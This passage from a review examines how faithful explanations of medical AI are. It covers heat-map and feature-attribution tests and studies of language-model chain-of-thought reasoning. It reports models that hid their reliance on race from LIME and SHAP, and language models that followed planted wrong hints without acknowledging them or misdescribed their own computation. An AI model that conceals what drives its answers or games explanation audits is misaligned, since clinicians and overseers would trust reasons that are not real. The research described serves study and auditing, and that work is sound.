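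Suppose a trial requires stage IV cancer and a kidney filtration rate of at least 60, and a patient has stage IV cancer but a rate of 48. VERDICT would reject the patient and identify the filtration rate as the pivotal condition. If the rate rises to 60 and nothing else changes, VERDICT must return "eligible". This holds in every case because the solver that finds the pivotal conditions uses the same formulas that produce the decision.

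Ordinary language models offer no such guarantee. The VERDICT paper tested several systems built on the older models GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 by asking why they had rejected patients, rewriting the records so that the stated reasons no longer applied, and running the systems again. The decisions flipped in only 27% to 65% of cases, depending on the system. Some decisions may have stayed the same because the records were rewritten badly, since a clinician who checked a sample judged only about 80% of the changes valid.

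The proof covers only the logical formulas. If the language model misreads a criterion or misses a diagnosis in the record, the solver's logic will be valid but its premise will be false. In a test on 363 pairs of patients and trials, VERDICT's answer differed from the reference answer in 59. The team traced 10 of these to misread text and 31 to how the system filled in missing information. A language model also writes the final explanation, and the proof does not cover its wording. One clinician compared VERDICT's explanations with those of two other systems, on 16 cases each, and mostly preferred VERDICT's. This is encouraging but very thin evidence. The test patients and their records were also synthetic.

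VERDICT also has an advantage over a pneumonia model because a trial's written criteria determine who is eligible, so changing the right facts changes whether a patient is actually eligible. No written rule determines who dies of pneumonia, and proving that some change would flip a risk score would not show that it affects survival. Even for trial matching, the proof does not show that anyone should try to bring about a pivotal condition. VERDICT gives the example of a patient who is ineligible because the trial accepts only stage IV cancer, and who would qualify if the disease got worse.

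## Computational tests of heat maps and feature lists

VERDICT's guarantee depends on explicit formulas, which most clinical models lack. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by altering the patient's data or the model and checking whether the explanation fits what the model then does, without relying on clinicians' opinions. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 124 medical-imaging studies from 2019 to 2024, found few standard protocols for such tests, and the choice of protocol can determine which explanations pass.

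### Deleting the inputs marked important

In a deletion test, the tester removes patches from a scan one at a time, starting with the patch that the heat map ranks highest, and reruns the model after each removal to record its confidence, until nothing is left. If the map is faithful, confidence should drop early, which makes the area under the confidence curve small. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the highest-ranked patches first, so a large area is better. Both tests need a comparison with patches taken in random order, because a model loses confidence once enough of any image is gone.

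In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran these tests on a model that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They compared seven heat-map methods on 116 scans and removed patches in four ways. Three painted over the patch with black, white or the darkest value in that scan. The fourth, attention masking, excluded the patch from the network's computation. The table gives the deletion areas for three of the heat-map methods, where lower is better.

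| How patches were removed | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method barely beat random order, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, all three methods clearly beat random order. The maps and the model were the same in both tests. The black value was far outside the range of real scans, so it probably disrupted the model wherever the tester put it. A hospital that tested only with black squares might have concluded that all of these heat maps were worthless.

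Which method does best also depends on how much of the curve is counted. With attention masking, Gradient Attention Rollout did better over the first 30% of patches, while Grad-CAM did better at insertion. The first 30% seems more relevant to a radiologist who only looks at the brightest area. The model was right on only 57% of the scans. Poolpol and colleagues argue, correctly, that a heat map should be faithful even to a poor model, but they don't know whether the ranking of methods would hold for a better model.

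The shape of a heat map can also affect its score. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) presents a method that draws finely detailed maps. On 180 medical images, it did at least as well as competing methods on the insertion test, but its multi-scale version did worse than most of them on the deletion test. Removing scattered pixels damages an image less than removing one solid block, so a blurry map can score better on a deletion test for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

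The same idea works for hospital records, where the tester removes features instead of patches. Two common measures are comprehensiveness, the drop in the predicted probability when the tester removes the features marked important, and sufficiency, the drop when the tester keeps only those features. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose a model gives a patient an 80% risk of death, which falls to 30% without the top five features and to 70% with only those five. Comprehensiveness is then 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.10.

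In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined the two measures into one score, comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency). They used it to compare six attribution methods on records from MIMIC-IV, a large public hospital dataset. They tested three models on each of three tasks, which were predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. SHAP scored higher than a random list of features in all nine pairings of model and task. So did Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a reference record to the patient's. LIME and DeepLIFT each scored lower than the random list in three pairings. A method that weights a network's attention by its gradients did best overall, but it works only on models with attention layers.

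Fan and colleagues advise against SHAP and LIME for such models, partly because explaining all 137,778 patients in the mortality data would take an estimated 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME. Those times matter for auditing a whole population, but explaining a single alert would take about eight seconds with SHAP and two with LIME, which a ward could easily tolerate. LIME's poor faithfulness is the better reason to avoid it, although they used only 200 samples per patient and more might have improved the result.

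A passing result shows that the marked inputs together affect the output more than randomly chosen inputs do. It doesn't show that the explanation correctly states how much each input contributes, or that the model's use of those inputs is medically sound. An explanation that marked asthma in the pneumonia model would pass, since removing the asthma term changes the predicted risk.

Deletion can also mislead by creating patients who could not exist. If a tester sets the breathing rate to zero and changes nothing else, the model has to score a record unlike any in its training data, and its output may be a poor guide to how it scores real patients. Slack and colleagues (2020) showed how someone could exploit this. LIME and SHAP both work by querying a model with artificial variations on a real record. Slack and colleagues built models that detected these variations and used a harmless feature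 to score them, but used race to decide real cases. LIME and SHAP could therefore list the harmless feature as the main reason for a decision. The same method could defeat a deletion test that relied on similarly artificial records.

### Randomising the model's weights

If a heat map reflects what a model has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and redrew the heat map after each step. Second, they trained a new network on images with shuffled labels, which it could memorise but which had no real link to the images. They point out that if a heat map looks the same whether the network was trained on CT scans with their true diagnoses or with randomly assigned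 ones, it cannot be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same maps however much of the network was random, and those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained model. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result, because randomising the weights scrambled the signs of its values but left the outline of the object visible. A person looking at the map might not have noticed that anything was wrong.

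Newer methods can still fail. *SVD-Fusion CAM* tested two of them, Eigen-CAM and LayerCAM, on networks so thoroughly randomised that they could no longer classify anything. The resulting maps had correlations of 1.000 and 0.920, respectively, with the maps from the original networks.

The main medical test of this kind is *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020, a preprint of a paper published in 2021). It compared eight methods on networks trained to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and pneumonia in chest X-rays. To pass, a method's map had to change under randomisation at least as much as its maps typically differed between two patients. Five of the eight methods failed on the pneumothorax images and two failed on the pneumonia images.

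Guided Backprop, which had failed in 2018, passed on both sets. The images and the pass mark were different, and *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the data. Guided Backprop also passed in that study on images designed to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. A failure is therefore a reason to suspect a method, but not to rule it out permanently.

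A pass proves even less, only that the map depends on the weights, which would also be true of a meaningless pattern computed from them. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* calls a pass "a weak guarantee". One of the methods it tested, LeGrad, failed. Randomising the last block of the network changed the predicted class for between a third and two thirds of the images, yet the maps kept correlations above 0.93 with the originals, so a vet would have seen nearly the same map beside a different diagnosis. *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* treats a pass as validation that its Grad-CAM maps give "reliable" insight into what drives the model's predictions, which is more than the test can show.

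### Planting a known cue

Imaging models often learn shortcuts, cues that correlate with a diagnosis in the training data but aren't part of the disease. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists documented examples, including the hospital where an X-ray was taken, chest drains, the markers that label left and right, and surgeons' ink on photographs of skin. Finding such cues is one of the main uses researchers propose for heat maps. Researchers can test whether the maps do this by planting a cue themselves, so that they know whether the model uses it.

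In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) did this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. For one group of models, they put a faint watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a useful clue. For a second group, they put it on half of each, which made it useless. A third group trained without watermarks. The first group learned the shortcut, as its AUC fell from 0.92 on similar images to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

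All five heat-map methods gave the watermark about twice the importance of an average pixel, whether or not the model had learned to use it. When models for which the watermark was a clue were compared with those for which it was useless, the presence of a watermark explained 61% to 70% of the variation in importance, while the type of training explained 2% to 3%. Clark and colleagues then reversed the brightness code, so that darker pixels had larger numbers. The pictures looked the same and the models were about as accurate, but three of the methods now mostly gave the watermark less importance instead of more. The maps evidently depended largely on how bright the pixels were.

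Heat maps of the models trained without watermarks are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than they seem. These models' AUC dropped from 0.90 to 0.85 on the images where most dogs and few cats had a watermark, so the unfamiliar mark was affecting their output and a faithful map should have shown some of that. The maps of the models trained with uninformative watermarks are stronger evidence, because those models' accuracy hardly changed. The percentages may not carry over to X-rays, but the design shows that a planted-cue test needs a second model that has seen the cue and not learned to rely on it, because a heat map that highlights the cue in one model proves little if it would do so in any model.

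In the best-known medical case, DeGrave and colleagues (2021) found that models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied partly on cues such as the markers printed on the image. Heat maps were part of the evidence, but the markers are bright and sharp-edged, so the heat maps might have highlighted them even if the models had not used them. The drop in accuracy on X-rays from other hospitals was stronger evidence that something was wrong. DeGrave and colleagues also used image-generating software to see what the models treated as signs of COVID-19.

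Newer work applies that approach directly to the model. *RoentMod* (2025) objects that experts have to go through large numbers of heat maps to find a shortcut, and presents software that adds a chosen disease to a real, normal chest X-ray. The team discarded images that looked unrealistic or showed an unintended disease, then measured how the model's predictions for the added disease and for others changed. If adding one disease raises the predicted probability of an unrelated one, the model has probably learned to associate the two. *RoentMod* used heat maps only as a follow-up check on which part of the image was responsible. This kind of test doesn't depend on the heat map being faithful, but the synthetic disease has to look real to a radiologist and affect the model's predictions as real disease would.

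### Agreement with a radiologist's outline

Many medical benchmarks score a heat map by its overlap with a radiologist's outline of the disease. This measures plausibility, so a faithful map of a model that relies on a chest drain would score badly.

Arun and colleagues measured overlap separately from their randomisation test, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On the pneumothorax images, the best method, XRAI, scored 0.224. It was the only method that did significantly better than a single average of all the training and validation outlines, used for every patient, which scored 0.142. A network trained specifically to draw outlines scored 0.404. XRAI also had the best overlap on the pneumonia images, but it failed the randomisation test on both sets, so the maps that looked most medically sensible were among those that depended least on what the model had learned.

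Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared heat maps with radiologists' ability to locate disease on chest X-rays. All seven heat map methods did significantly worse than the radiologists, as *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports. The maps may have misrepresented which parts of the image the models used, or the models may have used the wrong parts. Measuring a map's overlap with the diseased area cannot distinguish these possibilities. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), which scored five methods partly against outlines of pneumothorax, found that larger networks did not consistently produce better explanations.

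Poolpol and colleagues found the same gap. Most of their methods marked the lesion in malignant breast scans, but the methods' deletion scores differed widely. Arun and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants to locate disease use a model trained for that task. This is sensible, but the resulting outline would not explain why a separate diagnostic model gave its answer.

### When two methods disagree about one patient

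Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, can rank the same patient's features differently. LIME creates many slightly altered copies of the patient's record, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then lists the formula's coefficients. SHAP starts from a reference, such as an average patient, switches the inputs one at a time to the patient's values in every possible order, and averages the change in the prediction that each input causes.

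Suppose a sepsis score adds 10 points for each unit of lactate up to a level of 4 and nothing above that, and 1 point for each breath per minute. A patient has a lactate of 8 and a breathing rate of 24, while the reference patient has 1 and 16. SHAP gives lactate 30 points and breathing rate 8. If LIME samples only copies of this patient with a lactate near 8, it gives lactate no weight and ranks breathing rate first. Both lists are faithful, because SHAP's explains why this patient scores higher than the reference patient and LIME's shows which small changes would change the score from its current value. A doctor who saw both lists without that explanation would have to guess which to believe.

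Attribution methods often disagree in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Krishna and colleagues, who named this the disagreement problem, compared six methods on four datasets. They found median rank correlations below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings) between methods that people treat as interchangeable. The paper also cites a proof that no attribution method can have every property users would like, so better software will not remove all disagreement. It advises checking that two methods explain the same output, group the features in the same way and use the same reference before concluding that one is wrong. Many reported disagreements fail this check because the methods compute different quantities.

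Some variation in explanations comes from chance or from how the data are stored. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026) warns that LIME can give different lists for the same clinical note because it chooses its altered copies at random. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of software replacing an exact number, such as age, with a band. Only 0.8% to 5.8% of predictions switched class and overall accuracy hardly changed, but a large majority of cases got a materially different SHAP attribution. A hospital that checked only the predictions after such an update would miss the change in explanations.

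Users also cannot easily check a feature list by adding up the contributions. SHAP's contributions sum to the difference between the patient's prediction and the baseline, but a correct total does not show that SHAP divided that difference sensibly among the features. LIME's contributions do not sum to this difference, according to *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), so users cannot tell from the total whether something is missing.

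### Why the tests disagree as well

Running a faithfulness test on both lists may not settle such disputes, because the tests disagree too. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this with a small example in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. The table uses their numbers with invented clinical labels. The patient's score is 20, and "removing" a feature means replacing it with a reference value.

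| | List A | List B | List C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen level | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Breathing rate | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Pulse | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Temperature | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | **0** | 25.5 | 28 |
| Sufficiency: drop when only the top two remain (lower is better) | 19 | **13** | 14 |
| Comprehensiveness: drop when the top two are removed (higher is better) | 14 | 15 | **19** |

Infidelity is the average squared difference between each feature's listed share and the drop in the score when the tester removes that feature alone. List A has an infidelity of zero because its shares match the four drops of 12, 3, 2 and 1 exactly. But features can matter in combination, so a different list is the most faithful on each of the other two tests. List B scores best on sufficiency because breathing rate and pulse support a score of 7 without the other features, while oxygen level and breathing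 rate support only 1. List C scores best on comprehensiveness because removing pulse and temperature leaves only oxygen level and breathing rate.

Shanklin and colleagues show that eight existing tests fit one general formula, which they call the faithfulness functional. In simplified form it is

faithfulness = A[ℓ(s(x), s(x′))],

where x is the patient's actual record, x′ is an altered version and s is the model's score. The tester has to choose the comparisons, meaning which features to alter and which reference values to put in their place. The rule ℓ says what change in the score counts in the explanation's favour, such as a large drop or a close match with the listed share. A says how to combine the results of many comparisons, usually by averaging them. The formula covers tests that alter a patient's data, but leaves out those that alter or retrain the model.

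They argue that the tests disagree because a list of features is ambiguous. It could mean that each number predicts the effect of changing one input, or that the top few inputs are enough to produce the score. The right interpretation depends on how the list will be used. A nurse who suspects a faulty oxygen probe needs to know how the score would change if that one reading were different, which favours list A. A sufficiency test is more useful to a doctor who sees only the top two reasons and wonders whether they justify the alert.

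Their case study concerns letters in which banks tell Americans why they were refused credit. They argue that the reference should be an applicant close to the approval line, because the letter has to explain why the refused applicant fell short. The same reasoning suggests comparing a patient who triggered a ward alert at 65 with one just under 65. Comparing the patient with a healthy person would mostly produce reasons why anyone is in hospital.

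The letters also show that a sound method can still omit the most useful reason. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving 2 to each half of the pair, so a letter with room for two reasons lists missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either half of the pair would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. Similarly, a nurse given a two-item list might never recheck the reading that mattered most. Shanklin and colleagues offer no general rule for such cases, because testing features one at a time can also miss important reasons. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing only one doesn't change the score, so the test assigns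 no importance to either.

### Explanations when test results are missing

The choice of reference also strongly affected how much credit hidden tests received in Kamalov's dementia study. Kamalov took the complete records of 307 people with mild cognitive impairment, hid every combination of four items (MRI, an amyloid PET scan, spinal fluid results and genotype), and tried five ways of handling the gaps. The hidden items received 5% to 10% of the credit when one was hidden and 28% to 45% when all four were.

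One of the five approaches fills each gap with the average value from the training data. If the attribution method uses the same average as its reference, the misplaced credit is exactly zero. When Kamalov used a sample of real patients as the reference, the misplaced credit was 17.8%. A developer could therefore report a perfect result without improving anything. Accuracy would not have revealed the problem, since the AUC stayed between 0.88 and 0.90 for all five approaches, against about 0.91 with complete data. Some of the credit may be legitimate, because knowing that nobody ordered a test can be informative, and the study cannot separate this from credit for invented values.

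Kamalov then had four language models turn the attributions into 51,200 short reports for doctors. Some reports included claims that getting a missing test would, or would not, change the prediction. The missing tests had only been hidden, so Kamalov could check these claims by restoring the results. Restoring the PET scan moved the predicted risk by at least 10 percentage points in 26% to 43% of cases, depending on how the model handled missing data, while restoring the genotype did so in only 3% to 10%.

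Three small open models from the Qwen2.5 family were right in 27% to 41% of these claims, depending on the instructions. In 71% of their claims, they wrote that the missing test would matter, but it did in 26%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the opposite mistake, usually writing that the test would not matter. It was right in 17% of its claims when it wrote freely and 6% when the instructions also named the missing tests. With a fixed template, it was right in 82%. The list of attributions doesn't show how a missing result would change the prediction, so the language models had to guess.

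Accuracy rose to 69% for the open models and 99.9% for Claude when software checked each claim against the restored result and sent the wrong ones back for revision. But no hospital has that result for a patient who never had the scan. Kamalov's more practical suggestion is to run the model on hypothetical results. A screen could show the predicted risk with a positive PET scan and with a negative one. If both risks fall on the same side of the treatment threshold, the scan is unlikely to change the plan. This comparison would be faithful to the model by construction and would help clinicians decide what to order next. However, it would show only how the model responds to the scan result, and the model may weigh that result wrongly.

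## Computational tests of the reasons medical language models give

The language models in Kamalov's study only put another model's prediction into words. A language model that makes the diagnosis itself also writes the reasons for it, and nothing in the software forces the two to match. It produces both by repeatedly choosing words likely to follow the text so far, so its reasons can easily be plausible without being faithful.

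A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from its actual computation even in simple addition. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes work that traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on memorised patterns for numbers of about that size, but when asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

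Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Barez and colleagues found that 14 of 35 recent medical papers using the technique had methods or safety claims that depended on treating this text as an account of how the model decides. Few researchers have tested whether it is one in medicine. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) found that faithfulness was the least well covered of six aspects of clinical reasoning, and identified only one clinical study that removed cited evidence to see whether the answer changed.

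### Removing a cited finding

If a model cites a finding as a reason for its answer, one might expect deleting that finding from the question to change the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested this on six models, using 150 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.7-Flash, MiniMax-M2.5, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, and two medical models, MedGemma-27B and OpenBioLLM-8B. Each model answered a question and listed up to five clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time and asked again. A question's score is the share of cited concepts whose removal changed the answer.

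One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini cited five concepts in its explanation. Its answer stayed the same when the researchers deleted the small jaw and cleft palate, but changed when they deleted the heart defect. DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism also counted as changing the answer, for a score of 0.60 (three of five). These two were the model's own conclusions, not findings in the case, so it is unclear what the researchers deleted to test them.

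Overall, 23.3% of cited concepts changed the answer when removed. The average score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. Bolla and colleagues conclude that models can reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them with plausible medical language. These scores are weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may be true.

Exam cases usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis. Suppose a model diagnoses a heart attack when the evidence reaches 3 points, and chest pain, an abnormal heart tracing and a raised troponin level add 2 points each. Deleting any one of them leaves 4 points, so the answer doesn't change and the score is zero, even though the model used all three and listed them correctly. A model is also more likely to answer correctly when there is plenty of evidence, so redundant clues alone could give correct answers lower scores. Bolla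 and colleagues acknowledge that deletion can leave redundant clues in place. MiniMax scored 0.035 on the easiest questions and 0.382 on the hardest, which fits this explanation, though only 23 questions counted as hard.

Answers also vary between runs. The team asked each model every unchanged question ten times and recorded how often the answers matched, but did not subtract this variation from the removal scores. If 73% of runs give the same answer, two runs will differ at least 27% of the time. The table compares that minimum with the removal scores.

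| Model | Runs giving the same answer | Minimum chance that two runs differ | Cited concepts whose removal changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 73% | 27% | 28% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 83% | 17% | 28% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91% | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 8% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 92% | 8% | 33% |
| MedGemma-27B | 96% | 4% | 23% |

If answers varied as much in the removal test, OpenBioLLM's score could be almost entirely noise. Subtracting the noise would lower the 23.3%, making the cited concepts look even less influential. Noise would also weaken the comparison between correct and incorrect answers, because answers probably vary most on the questions models get wrong, and an unstable answer can flip whatever the researchers delete. Bolla and colleagues also found that models scored lower on questions they answered consistently (a correlation of −0.466).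 They warn that consistency may reflect a stable shortcut, but noise alone would also produce a negative correlation.

In the same study, pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. This low overlap is less surprising given that a single model, asked the same question repeatedly, shared only 3% to 14% of its concepts from one run to the next, perhaps partly because it worded them differently.

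In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) required every reasoning step to include an exact quotation from the question, which made it clearer what to delete. They tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 exam questions, blanking out one quotation at a time. This changed the answer for only 10% to 12% of the steps. Such a low rate can occur when the question repeats information. In one of their examples, they blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections" in a case about a baby, but the next sentence still mentioned that he had been in hospital several times with bacterial infections.

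Blanking out evidence corrected wrong answers more often than it made right answers wrong. For ChatGPT-5, the rates were 31% and 5%. Afolabi and colleagues interpret this as likely evidence that the model's stated reasons were unfaithful. But ChatGPT-5 had answered only 8 of the 100 questions wrongly, and rerunning those eight unchanged might have corrected some of them. A better removal test would compare the results with unchanged reruns and with deletions of findings the model had not cited. It would also delete related clues together.

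### Rewriting the case or corrupting the reasoning

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. They changed findings instead of deleting them, and checked the reasoning as well as the answer. Some edits turned "reports fever" into "does not report fever", while others swapped mild for severe or changed the patient's age or sex. For the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of edits neither changed the answer nor led the reasoning to mention the new fact.

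Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the unchanged answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. A short explanation can reasonably omit a fact that doesn't affect the answer, so the 72.9% figure partly reflects brevity. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might take a new fact into account without repeating it, although a language model that assessed the text by meaning gave a similar figure, 74.3%.

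The cases in which the answer changed are more worrying. The reasoning mentioned the new fact in 10.5% of all cases, whether or not the answer changed. In 2.9% of all cases, the answer changed and the reasoning mentioned the edit, while in 16.6% the answer changed and the reasoning did not mention it. The reasoning therefore mentioned only about one in seven of the edits that changed an answer. Two unusual models, Meditron-7B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, account for a large part of this. The clinicians also reviewed 75 changed answers, and both judged 10 of them harmful. In one, a patient with signs of sepsis was classified as non-urgent after a change in demographic details.

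Reasoning that does not reflect an edit to the question can still be faithful. When the researchers changed "acute" mountain sickness to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B kept discussing the acute form. It may have answered the original question, in which case its reasoning described the error accurately. A doctor who read that reasoning could have noticed that the model had misread the case.

Xu and colleagues also altered the reasoning by cutting it short, deleting or reordering steps, replacing a key word or inserting a neutral sentence, and then had the model continue from the altered text. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points for 11 of the 14 models. However, the question was still in the prompt, so a model could ignore the altered steps and solve it again. Asking for an answer without reasoning also made little difference, with a median gain of 0.4 points across nine models.

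Step-by-step reasoning may affect models' answers more with real clinical notes, mostly by making them worse. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on real clinical text. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the overall scores of 82 models. The study measured accuracy, not faithfulness, but the drop suggests that the written steps, or the request for them, affected the answers.

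Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" if it does not drive the answer, and unfaithful only if it misdescribes what drove the answer. Decorative reasoning can still be faithful, because an explanation written after a decision can describe that decision correctly. Their results support only the weaker claim, that the reasoning is decorative.

### Adding a hint

Removal and corruption tests can show that a stated reason has little effect, while hint tests can reveal an influence that the stated reasons omit. In a hint test, the tester adds a cue that points to a particular answer, keeps the cases where the model switches to that answer, and checks whether its reasons mention the cue.

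Afolabi and colleagues added a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The table shows how the three models responded on the same 100 questions.

| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

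A model trained to follow instructions might sensibly treat such a line as reliable information from the user, so the test may exaggerate how easily a stray remark in a patient's record would mislead it. The model's failure to mention the hint is the greater concern for clinicians. If a referral letter names the wrong diagnosis and the model adopts it, then supports it with sound physiology without mentioning the letter, the doctor could easily mistake this for independent confirmation. Claude chose the hinted answer about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned the hint.

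The last column of the table also depends on the rule for detecting acknowledgements. Afolabi and colleagues used software that searched for set phrases containing the word "hint". Its results matched their manual spot checks, but they note that it could miss subtler acknowledgements. The models also had only two to four sentences for their explanations.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, shows how much the rule can matter. Young applied three detectors to the same reasoning from 10,276 cases in which 12 open models had switched to a hinted answer. The share that acknowledged the hint was measured at 74.4% using a list of phrases, 82.6% when a panel of language models also checked for what the list missed, and 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, such as a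 professor's, the last two figures were 97.3% and 53.9%, mainly because the reasoning often mentioned the opinion without presenting it as a reason. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with one detector and seventh with another. If a hospital compared products on published rates of this kind, the differences would partly reflect which detectors were used.

Some hints stop working as models improve. Barez and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues that biased GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by arranging the examples so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as option B. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models' reasons never mentioned the pattern. When Afolabi and colleagues tried a similar arrangement, the three newer models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases, too few to show whether their reasons would have mentioned the pattern.

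Afolabi and colleagues also asked five doctors and ten lay people to rate the models' replies to 30 questions from a public medical forum. The doctors rated ChatGPT highest on most measures, including accuracy and completeness, and found almost no invented facts in any model's replies. The lay people rated the three models about equally. Among ChatGPT's replies, those the doctors considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for the lay people to understand. The doctors' ratings measured medical quality and plausibility, although the paper describes them as assessments of faithfulness.

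### Predicting the model's answer for another patient

The best evidence in favour of written reasons comes from testing whether they help a reader predict what the model will do with a similar patient, as they should if they reveal how the model decides. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 18 models with 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Three of the datasets were medical and covered heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer.

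The model under test first gives an answer and an explanation for one patient, for example that a man in his forties with a certain type of chest pain has heart disease. A predictor sees that answer and a second, real patient who differs in at most two features, and guesses the model's answer for the second patient. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

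If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 10 ÷ 30, or 33%. A gain of 100% would mean the explanation made every prediction correct.

Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains of 11% to 37%, and prediction accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues also estimated how much random variation limited the gains. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect predictor of the model's usual answers would have reached a gain of 78%, compared with the measured 36%, so most of the shortfall came from something other than random variation.

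However, predictability may have little to do with a model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced some explanations with ones written by a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, so about nine tenths of it remained even though the second model had no access to the original model's workings. The drop was smaller for the other four families. This drop is some evidence that models can report on their own decisions, but much of the benefit probably came from general reasoning that any competent model could supply.

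Explanations misled all five predictors in about 15% of cases for the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, and in 6% to 9% for leading commercial models, including 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In the breast cancer data, misleading explanations were 1.83 times as common when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiotherapy. A doctor considering radiotherapy might want to know how that choice affects the model's answer.

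The predictors were language models, so doctors might gain more or less from the same explanations. Being able to predict the model's answer does not show whether that answer is right for the patient, but it could help a doctor who suspects that an entry in the record is wrong and wants to know whether correcting it would change the answer.

The newest OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in these studies are GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, and all three companies have since released later generations. The removal and corruption tests mostly used older or much smaller models, and Xu and colleagues could not examine the reasoning of the commercial models. The results may not apply to current systems, but we have little reason to assume that newer models give better explanations. Among the commercial models that Mayne and colleagues tested, larger ones did not consistently give more informative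 explanations.

### Whether chain of thought is an explanation

In a paper first circulated in 2025, Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer without further checks. They set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought: each step must affect the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the reasoning, the text must include every critical cause of the answer, and the steps must be sound. They treat the last condition less strictly, because a chain of thought can accurately describe unsound reasoning.

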